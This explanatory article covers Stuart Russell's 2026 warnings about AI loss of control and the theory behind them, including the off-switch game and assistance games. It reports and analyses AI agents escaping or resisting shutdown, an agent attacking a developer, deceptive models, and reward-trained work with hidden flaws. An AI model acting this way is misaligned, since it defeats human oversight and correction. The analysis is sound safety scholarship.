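# Stuart Russell's February 2026 warning that the AI race is "Russian roulette" with humanity

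## What Stuart Russell said in New Delhi and Paris in February 2026

Stuart Russell is a British-born computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard university textbook on artificial intelligence (AI). For more than a decade he has argued that people may be unable to control machines more capable than themselves. In February 2026 he made that argument in New Delhi, where governments and technology companies were meeting for the AI Impact Summit, and a week later at a scientific conference in Paris. His most widely reported statement came from an interview with the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) on 17 February, in which he warned that AI companies are in an arms race that could end in human extinction, and that governments fail in their duty by allowing it.

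### The AFP interview

Katie Forster interviewed Russell for AFP, and outlets in several countries ran her text, including Courthouse News (*AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, 2026) and NDTV (*AI Arms Race Is 'Russian Roulette With Humanity,' Warns Top Researcher*, 2026). Russell said it was "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private entities "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". He warned that AI systems could take control, with human civilisation as "collateral damage". He believed that each of the people running the AI companies "wants to disarm" but that none could do so "unilaterally". Some had told him this privately, he added, and others had said it in public.

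In Russian roulette, a player loads one round into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at his own head, with about a one in six chance of dying. In Russell's version, the players endanger everyone else. He also thinks the odds are worse. In "The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI", an early December 2025 episode of Steven Bartlett's podcast *The Diary Of A CEO*, he said that the developers' own estimates of the chance of extinction exceed the odds in the game.

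Some of the wording in the coverage is not Russell's. Forster's opening sentence said, without quotation marks, that he was calling for governments to pull the brakes. The European Conservative's *Top Scientist* (2026) then put the phrase in quotation marks in its headline. Forster also wrote in her own words that the onus to save the species rests on world leaders, and that investors would fire a company head who stopped, though Russell has made the second point himself elsewhere. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, attributed to him the view that many executives ignore or gloss over the risks. Forster reported him saying nearly the opposite, that they understand the dangers, and Bove did too a few paragraphs later.

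Russell said it "really helps" if each government understands the issue, and that this was why he had come. In the remarks AFP quoted, he did not call for a particular law or a halt.

### Russell and the summit

Russell, who was 63 at the end of 2025, took up AI at school in England, began a doctorate at Stanford in 1982 and joined the Berkeley faculty in 1986. His textbook with Peter Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first appeared in 1995, and some of the people who now run AI companies probably learned from it. He told Bartlett that in about 2013, on sabbatical in Paris, he realised that success in building superhuman machines could be a catastrophe, and he switched his research to making them safe. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Its goal is "provably beneficial" AI, meaning systems that could be shown mathematically to act in people's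 interest. The OECD's profile, *Stuart Russell*, also lists an OBE and the BBC's Reith Lectures, both from 2021.

Russell is less pessimistic than the headlines suggest. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025) compares his view with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Russell disagreed with them. He thinks safe superintelligent AI is possible, by a "long, narrow, difficult technology path" that the companies are not following. He has a stake in that opinion, since the path involves the kind of research his centre does.

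Russell is also president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which co-hosted one of the February events and organised another. In New Delhi, he described it as a democratic scientific and professional society with several thousand members and nearly 200 affiliated organisations, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026).

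The New Delhi summit was the fourth in a series that Britain began at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and that continued in Seoul and Paris. *India kicks off AI Impact Summit amid rising safety concerns* (Hubenko and Kapoor, 2026) reported that the five-day summit opened on Monday 16 February and that India was the first developing country to host one. *From disaster risk to food security, UN presses for people-centred AI* (UN India, 2026) reported that the organisers expected more than 20 heads of state, over 60 ministers and at least 500 AI experts. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) listed Russell among those attending an official preparatory meeting in New Delhi the previous autumn.

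Russell was warning a difficult audience. Forster noted that the three earlier summits had produced only voluntary agreements from companies. The host government had other priorities, and India's IT minister said on the day of Russell's interview that the country expected more than $200 billion of AI investment within two years. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a meeting at which spreading and adopting AI replaced safety as the main theme.

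### The terms he uses

Russell's warning is about machines that did not exist in February, and much of the disagreement about it comes from how people describe them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the full range of mental work. Russell told Bartlett that an AGI should also be able to operate robots, because a good part of human intelligence goes into managing a body. However, he did not think that lacking a body would make a system safe. A system that can write to most of the world's population in their own languages, all day long, can get a great deal done through them.

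Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. Sam Altman, the head of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, said at the summit that early versions might be only a couple of years away, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shares much of Russell's concern, considers AGI a poor milestone. In Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), from the same week, he pointed to the "jagged" abilities of AI systems, which are strong at some tasks and weak at others. On that view, a system could acquire a dangerous skill while still failing at things most people find easy, and a government that waited for AGI before acting might wait too long. The objection does little to weaken Russell's case, because he fears a loss of control, and that depends on a system's particular abilities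 and what it can do with them.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off AI systems that affect them. Russell describes it as the point where "we no longer have a say in what happens", as Gardels quoted him in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* in the summer of 2026. He does not think there is a sharp line. He places another threshold earlier, which is harder to see, when the time left before control is lost becomes shorter than the time researchers need to work out how to keep it. He said most of the people he talks to believe that moment has passed.

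An AI agent is a system that takes actions by itself, such as running code or sending messages, to carry out a task. Companies already sell AI agents, and most of the incidents Russell cited in February involved them.

When Bartlett asked whether he would press a button that stopped all progress in AI, Russell answered "Not yet", because he still saw a decent chance of guaranteeing safety. In October 2025, however, he had joined some 800 people in signing a letter that called for a ban on superintelligence until developers could build it safely. In *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), a Handelsblatt interview from 29 January, he likewise said that companies working towards AGI or superintelligence must prove that it is safe and that it benefits people. He therefore wants governments to restrict only this kind of AI, and only until someone supplies the proof. It is unclear whether anyone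 could do so soon, and Russell admitted to the newspaper that even defining "safe" is difficult for AI, unlike for an aeroplane.

### The other February appearances

Russell also spoke at the Ind.AI Summit, which the Indian broadcaster NDTV held in New Delhi. The summit took place by Wednesday 18 February, when Hindustan Hindi News' *Humans Are Losing Control* (2026) reposted one of NDTV's reports. Russell spoke more bluntly to this television audience. NDTV's *We Are Losing Control* quotes him as saying, "We seem to be in the process, today, of losing control." He supported this with incidents from the preceding weeks, including one in which an AI agent published an attack on a software developer who had rejected its code.

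NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, a second report of the same event, contains the most concrete request Russell made of governments in New Delhi. He wanted them to survey the possible harms and set the highest risk they would accept for each kind, as regulators do for nuclear power stations. He also repeated a company head's remark that a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl might be the best case, since it would make governments regulate.

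Wednesday 18 February was also AI Safety Connect Day. AI Safety Connect holds meetings on the safety of the most capable AI systems alongside each summit and at the UN General Assembly, and IASEAI co-hosted the New Delhi meeting. Lokmat Times' *AI Safety Connect convenes 250 global leaders in New Delhi* (2026) puts the audience at around 250, from governments, international bodies, universities and frontier companies, which build the most capable models. The Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, told them that middle-sized countries were not "powerless spectators". Bengio expected AI to be able to do most human cognitive tasks within years. Cyrus Hodes, a co-founder of the organisation, complained that the word "safety" kept being left out of the summits' titles. The first was called the AI Safety Summit, and this one was the AI Impact Summit. Russell's own session was more technical than anything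 he told reporters. He and the moderator, Adam Gleave of the research group FAR AI, discussed inverse reinforcement learning, a method by which a machine infers what people want from what they do, and protocols for keeping AI systems under control.

On Friday 20 February, Russell opened a panel of senior policymakers at the summit itself. The speakers included Mathias Cormann, secretary-general of the OECD, ministers from Singapore and Malaysia, a vice-president of the World Bank, and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in the AI company Anthropic. Russell had only a few minutes, and this time he mentioned neither roulette nor extinction. He divided the work into a technical problem, how to build systems that are safe and ethical, and a governance problem, how to ensure that nobody builds any other kind. He argued that the governance problem requires coordination between countries because the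 harms cross borders, whether psychological damage to the next generation or the complete loss of human control. A country therefore cannot protect itself by regulating only its own companies.

In response, Cormann said that governments and companies should occasionally slow down, or even pause, to test and audit systems, and conceded that this was not always popular. Josephine Teo, the Singaporean minister, pointed out that the technology her citizens rely on comes from elsewhere, so a small state does not always get to set the rules. Russell had not repeated his charge of dereliction in front of them, and neither addressed it.

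Russell next appeared in a filmed conversation with the journalist Shoma Chaudhury, Synapse's *Don’t produce superintelligence until you know how to control it* (2026), on a page dated 21 February. He then went to Paris, where IASEAI opened its second annual conference with UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific body, on Tuesday 24 February. More than 1,300 people had registered by the previous Friday. The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* reports that he opened by asking the audience to imagine, "just hypothetically", that the world was working on something like AGI and had put tests in place, and that the systems began to fail them and behave dangerously. Russell said this had already begun. He described agents escaping human control or plotting to escape it, and called such behaviour "flashing warning signals" for policymakers.

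### What was new

Russell had made most of the argument before. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he described his research as an attempt to find out how people can keep power, forever, over entities that will become more powerful than they are. He put the same question to NDTV in almost the same words. In 2023 he also told a World Economic Forum podcast that companies should not build AGI unless they already knew how to retain control over it. A year before New Delhi, ahead of the Paris summit, he demanded guarantees against mass harm in another interview with AFP. SpaceWar's *AI risks 'disaster' without 'cast-iron guarantees'* (2025) takes its title from that demand.

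The vivid material dates from December 2025. On 2 December Russell gave pre-trial testimony in a lawsuit, and PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* later picked out an exchange from it about the risk of extinction. Two days later Bartlett released the podcast, in which Russell used a harsher form of the roulette image, saying the companies were coming into people's houses and "putting a gun to the head of our children" without asking permission. The Chernobyl story appears in both the podcast and Whitworth's interview from the same month. Russell also reproached governments in the podcast, asking Bartlett why they allowed this and answering that the companies dangle $50 billion cheques in front of them. The phrase "arms race" was at first somebody else's, and Russell used it in Whitworth's interview to report the view of a company head he would not name.

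In New Delhi, Russell spoke of governments' duty and didn't mention the cheques. This was tactful, given where he was, and it was also a better argument. The remedy for the scandal of a government taking money to look away is to replace that government, but a duty applies to every government, including those that no AI company has tried to win over.

His claim about the company heads also became broader. In December he relied on those he had talked to, and he told Bartlett that he had not discussed the matter with Altman. By February he was making the claim about "each of the CEOs of the main AI companies", though he qualified it with "I believe". That qualification matters because private conversations with several of them are not evidence about all of them.

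The larger change was in how close he thought the danger was. In December he told Whitworth that the existential threat felt "quite a lot closer" than it had four years before, but he also thought that chatbots built on language models "may have reached pretty much the plateau". He put the chance that the AI investment bubble would burst at 75 per cent and hoped for a decade of respite. The plateau did not come, and by February he was saying that the loss of control was under way. In June, *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026) reported the same warning in German. That summer, in the conversation Gardels drew on, he described the newer reasoning models as having "in principle" no formal limits. Russell had underestimated how far this technology would go. That makes him a less reliable guide to dates, but it hardly weakens the warning, which he had been giving even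 while he expected the technology to stall.

### Jobs and young people

Russell also raised a more immediate concern in the AFP interview. "We are creating human imitators," he said, and the natural use of an imitator is to replace the person it imitates. Developers train language models on enormous quantities of human writing until the output resembles what a person would have written. Unlike a spreadsheet, which does something people do badly, such a system does what an office worker already does, so an employer will naturally compare its price with the worker's wages.

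Forster paraphrased Russell as saying that back-office work in India was ripe for such replacement. The country has large customer-service and technical-support industries, and shares in its outsourcing firms had just plunged over fears about AI assistants. Indian IT shares lost $68.6 billion, according to a headline that The Star ran beside its report of the Paris speech. These losses are evidence of what investors expected, but they don't measure job losses, because an outsourcing firm can lose value simply because its clients will pay less for the same work.

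Two months earlier, in December, Russell had been more doubtful. He told Whitworth he was not convinced that AI was about to make millions of jobs redundant, and called the evidence for its usefulness "pretty mixed", even in routine programming. The two statements are compatible if the Indian remark was about which jobs are exposed and the December one was about how soon they will disappear. He also thinks the exposure extends beyond back-office jobs, and told Handelsblatt in January that AI could soon replace top managers.

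He also sensed a backlash against AI, "particularly among younger people", which he attributed to dehumanization rather than fear of extinction. When machines take over answering questions, making decisions and making plans, he said, "you are turning someone into less than a human being", and young people do not want that. He had raised a related worry with Bartlett, that nobody can describe a functioning society in which almost everyone does nothing of economic value.

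The remark is weak evidence of a trend, because Russell gave AFP no survey and a professor's impression of young people rests largely on the students he meets. Those students do not all resist AI. Russell believed it had written a couple of the papers he was marking the evening before he talked to Whitworth. People can resent a technology and still use it. But a generation that objects to AI doing its thinking would want different rules from the ones Russell asks for, perhaps limits on AI in schools and offices. Governments could adopt all of those without slowing the race to superintelligence.

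## Why a more capable machine could escape human control

Russell's warning rests on an argument much older than chatbots. In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing gave two talks on BBC radio about machines that could think. In one, he imagined people keeping such machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". In the other, he supposed the machines would soon outstrip human abilities, so that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He gave little reason for this expectation, and historians disagree about how serious he was, because he enjoyed teasing intellectuals who thought no machine could do their work.

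Russell (2024), in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, argues that people have power over the world because of their intelligence, so more intelligent machines would have more power, and people could not expect to keep them under control forever. The argument is incomplete, because intelligence is only one source of power, and a brilliant prisoner can spend his life in a cell. It also matters what the machines would do with their power. Russell therefore prefers to ask what mathematical problem people could set a machine so that they would be happy with the result, however well the machine solved it. He has worked on that question for more than a decade, and he thinks the usual way of building AI is a bad answer to it.

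### A wrong objective

In the textbook picture of AI, a designer gives the machine a fixed objective, which works as a score for every possible outcome, and the machine looks for the actions with the highest expected score. Russell calls the trouble with this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, got his wish, and starved. In one of Russell's modern versions, a machine told to prevent climate change eliminates people because they cause it. In another, from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives tumours to the whole human population so that it can test millions of drugs at once.

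Both machines cause harm because their objectives leave out something people care about, not because they are malicious or stupid. Whatever is left out doesn't affect the score, so the machine will give up any amount of it for a slightly better score. A weak machine with the same objective does little harm, because it never finds the extreme solution or cannot carry it out. The problem therefore gets worse as machines improve, even if designers become no more careless.

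The obvious reply is that somebody would notice and switch the machine off.

### Why a machine might resist being switched off

Russell argues that a machine with a goal has a reason to stop people switching it off, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose a robot scores 1 for delivering a coffee and 0 otherwise, and there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. If it leaves its off switch alone, its expected score is 0.9. If it can disable the switch and lose only 0.05 points for doing so, its expected score is 0.95, so it disables the switch. It doesn't need to fear death to do this. The same reasoning applies to almost any objective that the robot can achieve only while it is running.

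The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the general point in 2008. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, applies it to Turing's idea of cutting the power. It suggests that switching off an advanced system may be no easier than beating AlphaGo, one of the strongest Go programs of its day, at Go. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a more formal version for machines with incomplete information. If shutdown scores zero forever and a catastrophe scores anything above zero, a machine that only maximises its score has reason to choose the catastrophe.

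The argument in the coffee calculation also depends on several assumptions. If disabling the switch carried a penalty of 0.2, the robot would leave it alone. The robot must also plan far enough ahead to take shutdown into account, and be able to prevent it. A program whose objective covers only its next answer gains almost nothing by surviving. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, the philosopher Neth (2025) claims only that machines have this incentive "in many cases", which is about as much as the reasoning supports. Getting from a robot that guards its switch to a loss of human control requires two more assumptions, that people are a serious threat to the machine's plans and that the machine is capable enough to remove the threat.

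### Objectives that nobody wrote down

Developers train a chatbot to imitate human writing and then adjust it by rewarding some of its behaviour, rather than giving it an objective of the textbook kind. Russell thinks this makes matters worse. He argued in 2024 that the simplest way for a system to imitate something with goals is to acquire similar goals, which it will then pursue for itself instead of helping people with theirs. His example was chatbots that try to persuade people to marry them, which he called "a perfectly normal human goal, but a perfectly deviant machine goal".

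Hindustan Times' *Imitation learning could give AI self-preservation instinct* (2026) reports him saying in November 2026 that systems trained on human data could also learn self-preservation, and might take "pre-emptive" action against people. The coffee robot works out that it has to survive, whereas an imitator could pick up the habit from humans, who evolved to survive. Either would be enough to cause trouble, but they need different remedies, and a test in which a model resists shutdown may not show which one caused the resistance.

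Russell's inference is plausible but not conclusive. A novelist can write a convincing marriage proposal without wanting to marry anyone, and a language model may likewise produce the words of a character whose goals it does not have. This distinction matters a good deal for a chatbot but less for an AI agent, because an agent that plays the part of a machine resisting shutdown has still resisted shutdown.

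Training by reward adds a further uncertainty because developers choose the target but not the internal process a model learns for reaching it. As Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains, a model starts by behaving more or less at random, and whenever its behaviour comes closer to the target, training shifts it towards whatever process produced that behaviour. A model rewarded for correct work may have learned to do correct work, or to do work that its graders believe is correct. Nobody can tell which until the graders miss something. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites research finding that when graders see only part of what happened, training on their feedback can produce work that looks good but has hidden flaws.

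Developers learn how a model behaves largely by testing it. In 2026 OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

### The assistance game

Russell's remedy is to design machines to be uncertain about the objective they are meant to pursue. In an assistance game, a person and a machine are both scored on how well things turn out for the person, but at first only the person knows what she wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) defined this game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using the title as its name. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) states the idea as three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences,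 it is initially uncertain what these are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

Astral Codex Ten illustrates the difference with a babysitting robot programmed to take the children to the park on Saturdays. One Saturday the park is on fire, and the mother barricades the door and screams at the robot not to go. If the robot's fixed objective is to make the trip, she is an obstacle to it, but if its objective is to do whatever she wants, the barricade is strong evidence that she does not want the trip, and the robot stays home.

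Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the person in this game can get a better result by acting in ways that teach the machine than by behaving as she would alone. The machine benefits from asking questions and trying to learn. Russell expects a machine that plays this game to leave alone parts of the world that it is not sure people want changed. In the extreme case, he says, it would willingly let people switch it off.

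### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined that last claim in a game simple enough to solve by hand. A robot is considering some action. Call the action's value to the person U, which is negative if the action would harm her. The robot does not know U, but it has a probability for each possible value. It has three options:

- It can act at once, without giving the person a say. This is worth E[U], the average of U over the robot's probabilities.
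- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. A person who knows U will allow the action if U is positive and switch the robot off if U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)].

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. Its average is therefore at least as large as both E[U] and 0, so the robot never does worse on average by waiting. If it thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than either alternative.

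Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.7 and −15 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because the person stops the action whenever it would do harm. The difference of 4.5 is the average harm her veto prevents, and therefore the value of the off switch under the robot's own objective.

When somebody reaches for the switch, a robot in an assistance game learns that its plan was bad, whereas the coffee robot loses points. This depends on the person basing the decision on U. If the robot were switched off at random, it would learn nothing from the event and would have every reason to prevent it.

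### Where the guarantee runs out

People make mistakes, however. Let the person choose wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. She then allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 15 × e, which comes to 7 − 11.5e. This beats 2.5 only when e is below 4.5 ÷ 11.5, or about 0.39. The robot would put up with a rather poor supervisor, but only because it is so unsure itself. The same sum looks very different for a more confident robot:

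| Robot's probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a person who never errs | Error rate above which the robot stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2.50 | 7.00 | 39% |
| 0.95 | 8.75 | 9.50 | 7.3% |
| 0.99 | 9.75 | 9.90 | 1.5% |

At 99 per cent confidence, the robot would bypass a person who makes one mistake in fifty. If it were certain, it would bypass anyone who ever makes a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is imperfect, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it has some uncertainty.

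Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same trade-off when they assume that people err mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C). Here π′ is how sharply the person's willingness to allow the action rises with U, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The case for waiting is stronger when the robot is more uncertain or the person has better judgment. Sometimes the robot should not wait. In their example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

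Keeping the robot permanently unsure would not solve the problem. In the same paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra doubt reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. Asking also takes up people's time. In the example above, the robot would stop asking if each question reduced the payoff by more than 4.5.

The theorem offers no protection against a robot that is confident and wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot with a 10 per cent chance of having a sign error in its formula for human reward, and the robot doesn't know about this possibility. In half of the cases with the error, it mistakes a heavy loss for a large gain and ignores the instruction to shut down, and the person loses 50 points. That is only 5 per cent of all cases, but the person can never gain more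 than 2 points, so she has no strategy with a positive expected result. A hard-wired rule to obey the instruction solves the problem, but only until the robot finds a way to avoid situations in which somebody can give it. Carey concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". That seems right, because people want an off switch mainly for when they have made a mistake.

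Even a correct model does not ensure that a machine will always defer to a person if the machine knows things that the person does not. Garber and colleagues, including Russell, show this with an assistant that runs code to delete a user's files. The user knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows which of the two its code suits. The wrong code does little damage on the new system but crashes the old one. If the assistant always asks first, the pair score 1 on average. If it asks only about code for the new system and runs code for the old one without asking, they score 1.75. The assistant still serves the user, since they share the score, but it no longer leaves every decision to her. In some games, giving the person more information leads the machine to defer less. These results are awkward for Russell's programme, because the systems he worries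 about most would know a great deal that people do not.

Neth argues that even ordinary miscommunication can remove a machine's reason to ask before acting. He considers an assistant that is 90 per cent sure its owner wants an expensive hotel. The booking's value to her is spread evenly between −10 and 90, so booking outright is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. A chance of little more than 1 per cent that the assistant mistakes yes for no, or no for yes, eliminates the advantage of asking. Neth also objects that the theorem requires a machine to update its probabilities exactly, which is computationally intractable in general, and that a machine aware of its own fallibility can sometimes have reason to refuse free information.

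The game also includes only one person. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) extends it to several people with different preferences, and shows that an impossibility theorem like those in voting theory applies. If a machine adds up what an action is worth to everybody, anyone who dislikes the action has a reason to exaggerate. It is also unclear what deferring means when one person wants the machine on and another wants it off. Russell accepts that this work is unfinished. He also worries that a machine might satisfy people's preferences by changing them, which he regards as one of the major philosophical problems for his approach.

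The widest gap is between the game and the systems that companies sell. The robot in the game has explicit probabilities about what people want. A language model consists of a vast number of numerical settings adjusted by training, and nobody knows how to write such probabilities into them. Neth points out that nothing in the transformer, the design behind most language models, obviously corresponds to a rule for making decisions. According to Astral Codex Ten, Russell replied that this is a limit of deep learning, not of AI in general, and that future systems might combine deep learning with parts that people can program.

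Researchers have made some progress on assistance games. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, a program that plays an assistance game in the building game Minecraft, where it helps with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. But in 2024 Russell admitted that his field was not ready to tell people to replace ChatGPT with such a system.

### Is a takeover plausible?

Yann LeCun, who won computing's highest award together with Bengio and led AI research at Facebook for years, doubts that more capable machines would seek power. He thinks people seek power because they evolved in groups where it was an advantage, and that intelligence itself doesn't produce that drive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a 2015 interview with him for the claim that an AI has no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody programs it to preserve itself. In a 2019 Facebook debate with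 Russell, LeCun added that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.

The coffee robot example answers the point about drives, since the robot has none and still disables its off switch. It does not fully answer the point about safeguards, because a designer could give the robot a large penalty for touching the switch. Russell's objection is that this runs into the Midas problem again, since people would have to specify the safeguards completely and a capable machine will find what they left out. LeCun's evolutionary argument is also weaker now. It suits a machine that engineers design from scratch, but today's developers train their models on the writing of humans, whose drives he had in mind.

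Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, object to a different step. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish what a system can do from the power it has, and argue that it gains power only as organisations adopt it, which usually takes decades. They say a machine that took its instructions too literally would fail at unimportant jobs long before anyone gave it an important one. An Indian sceptic interviewed for *When You Say AI Is Going To End Humanity* (Warrier, 2026) makes a similar point, that "a long set of decisions" stands between an AI system and any effect on the real world.

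This is a good objection to the Midas stories, in which one careless instruction leads to disaster. It is weaker against a system that behaves well only as long as people can correct it, because its success in minor jobs is then poor evidence of how it will behave in major ones. Russell told Whitworth that superintelligence would be like an aeroplane that the whole world boards, that never lands, and that has to work perfectly without anyone ever having tested it. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that the world can adopt it gradually. They are probably right about hospitals and courts, where rules and liability slow adoption, but less obviously right about AI agents, which are already on sale.

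Yudkowsky and Soares criticize the assistance game from the opposite position, that there is no safe route to superintelligence. In the game, the robot waits because the person knows something it does not. Their institute's main objection, which they call the problem of fully updated deference, is that the robot could instead keep her away from the off switch, study people until it had nothing useful left to learn, and then act on its conclusions. If those conclusions were wrong, nobody could switch it off.

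Russell gave several replies in the exchange that Astral Codex Ten published:

- The machine could settle on a terrible objective only if its designers had given the true one a probability of zero at the start, which they should never do.
- If its final picture of human preferences were off by 0.1 per cent, people would probably still be far better off than without its help.
- Continuing to observe is itself an action, and unless it were guaranteed to be harmless, the machine would have reason to ask permission for that too.

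Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops learning when it expects further evidence to be worth less than the effort of getting it, which can happen before it is certain. He thinks the machine would stop far from what people want under any rule for learning human values that anyone now knows how to write.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the main question is whether the machine could end up with a wrong picture of human preferences that nobody can correct. In Carey's sign error example it does, so Russell cannot rule this out by mathematics alone. Yudkowsky's stronger claim, that every available rule ends badly, is also unproven. Russell persuasively compares the assistance game to writing down a method for finding square roots when somebody has asked for the square root of a trillion-digit number. The method is far easier to get right than a guess at the answer. However, someone still has to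 get the method right, and with a superintelligent machine there may be no second attempt.

In addition to assistance games, Russell proposed "formal oracles" in 2024, which are systems that only choose the next valid step in a mathematical proof. He said such a system could not lie and might still be enormously useful. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* instead ranks a machine's objectives in strict order and does not rely on uncertainty about preferences.

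### Language models and the plateau

For years Russell doubted that language models would become the machines he was warning about. In 2024 he said that they might be a detour on the route to AGI, one of the few things he and LeCun agreed on. His co-author Norvig disagreed, and thought that developers had already found the basic template, as the Wright brothers had for the aeroplane. In December 2025 Russell told Whitworth that the models might have reached a plateau because of a shortage of data: "We've used up all the high-quality text in the universe."

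Other AI researchers shared his view. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, The Decoder reported LeCun's view that gains from models trained purely on text were starting to slow. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* reports that Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted that making models a hundred times larger would make a difference but would not transform what they could do. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin describes how forecasters brought their dates for AGI forward when reasoning models appeared, then pushed them back.

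Events in 2026 contradicted them. On 19 November, *AI #195* (Zvi, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all just released new models. Zvi judged that capabilities were advancing "scary fast" and that superhuman AI researchers might arrive within a year, but might not. Russell may have been right that good text was running out, but he was wrong to suppose that progress depended on it. Sutskever had already said, citing only talk on Twitter, that companies were using more computing power to train models by reward than to train them to predict text.

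That shift affects the argument as well as the timetable. An agent that developers have rewarded for finishing long tasks cannot finish one after somebody switches it off, so the coffee example fits it much better than it fits a pure imitator, which has no outcome to protect.

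## Do the heads of AI companies want to stop?

Russell says that the heads of AI companies share his fear and would stop if they could. If he is right, a law that slowed every company down would give them something they already want, but otherwise some of the richest companies in the world would resist it.

### What Russell says they told him

Whitworth reported that the unnamed company head whom Russell cited in December 2025 had told Russell, "Any one of us can't pull out." In February Russell told AFP he believed that each of the company heads "wants to disarm". At the NDTV event the same week, he said that "pretty much all the leading CEOs" had admitted there was an enormous risk to humanity, and that in private they say, "I wish I could stop".

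Russell told AFP that some AI company heads had said so openly, but according to NDTV, he said that only Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had.

Outsiders cannot check the private conversations. There is little reason to think Russell invented them, but he may not have spoken to every company head. As of December he had not discussed the matter with Altman, and he told Whitworth that he had not talked to Elon Musk, the head of xAI, "for years". He may have spoken to both by February. Company heads also have a reason to sound sympathetic when they meet a well-known critic, and privately wanting to stop does not commit them to stopping.

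Public statements are a better test, as long as one doesn't read too much into them. A company head can think AI is dangerous without wanting to slow its development, and can want to slow it without wanting to stop.

### The public record before September 2026

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, signed it. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, did not. The signatures are good evidence that the three who signed took the danger seriously, or wanted people to think they did. They are no evidence that anyone wanted to slow down, because the statement contains no request for companies to do anything. The October 2025 letter on superintelligence did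 contain a request, and Whitworth notes that Altman, Amodei and Musk didn't sign it.

Altman's early public statements about AI are mostly about its dangers. In the AFP story that Courthouse News ran, Russell pointed out that even Altman had said on the record that AI could lead to human extinction. Altman's clearest statements about the speed of AI development came later, in September 2026.

Hassabis had said in January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, that "maybe it would be good to have a slightly slower pace" so that society could get this right. When asked on another panel whether he would support a pause if every company and country joined in, he answered, "I think so." Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, which reported both remarks, called the overall message "one of helplessness".

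Amodei agreed with Hassabis at Davos that a slower pace would be better for the world. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, told him that he could just slow down. *AGI timelines, AI chips, and a race no one can stop* reports that Amodei said he couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. A few days later he published a long essay about the "real danger" of AI, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised as civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly.

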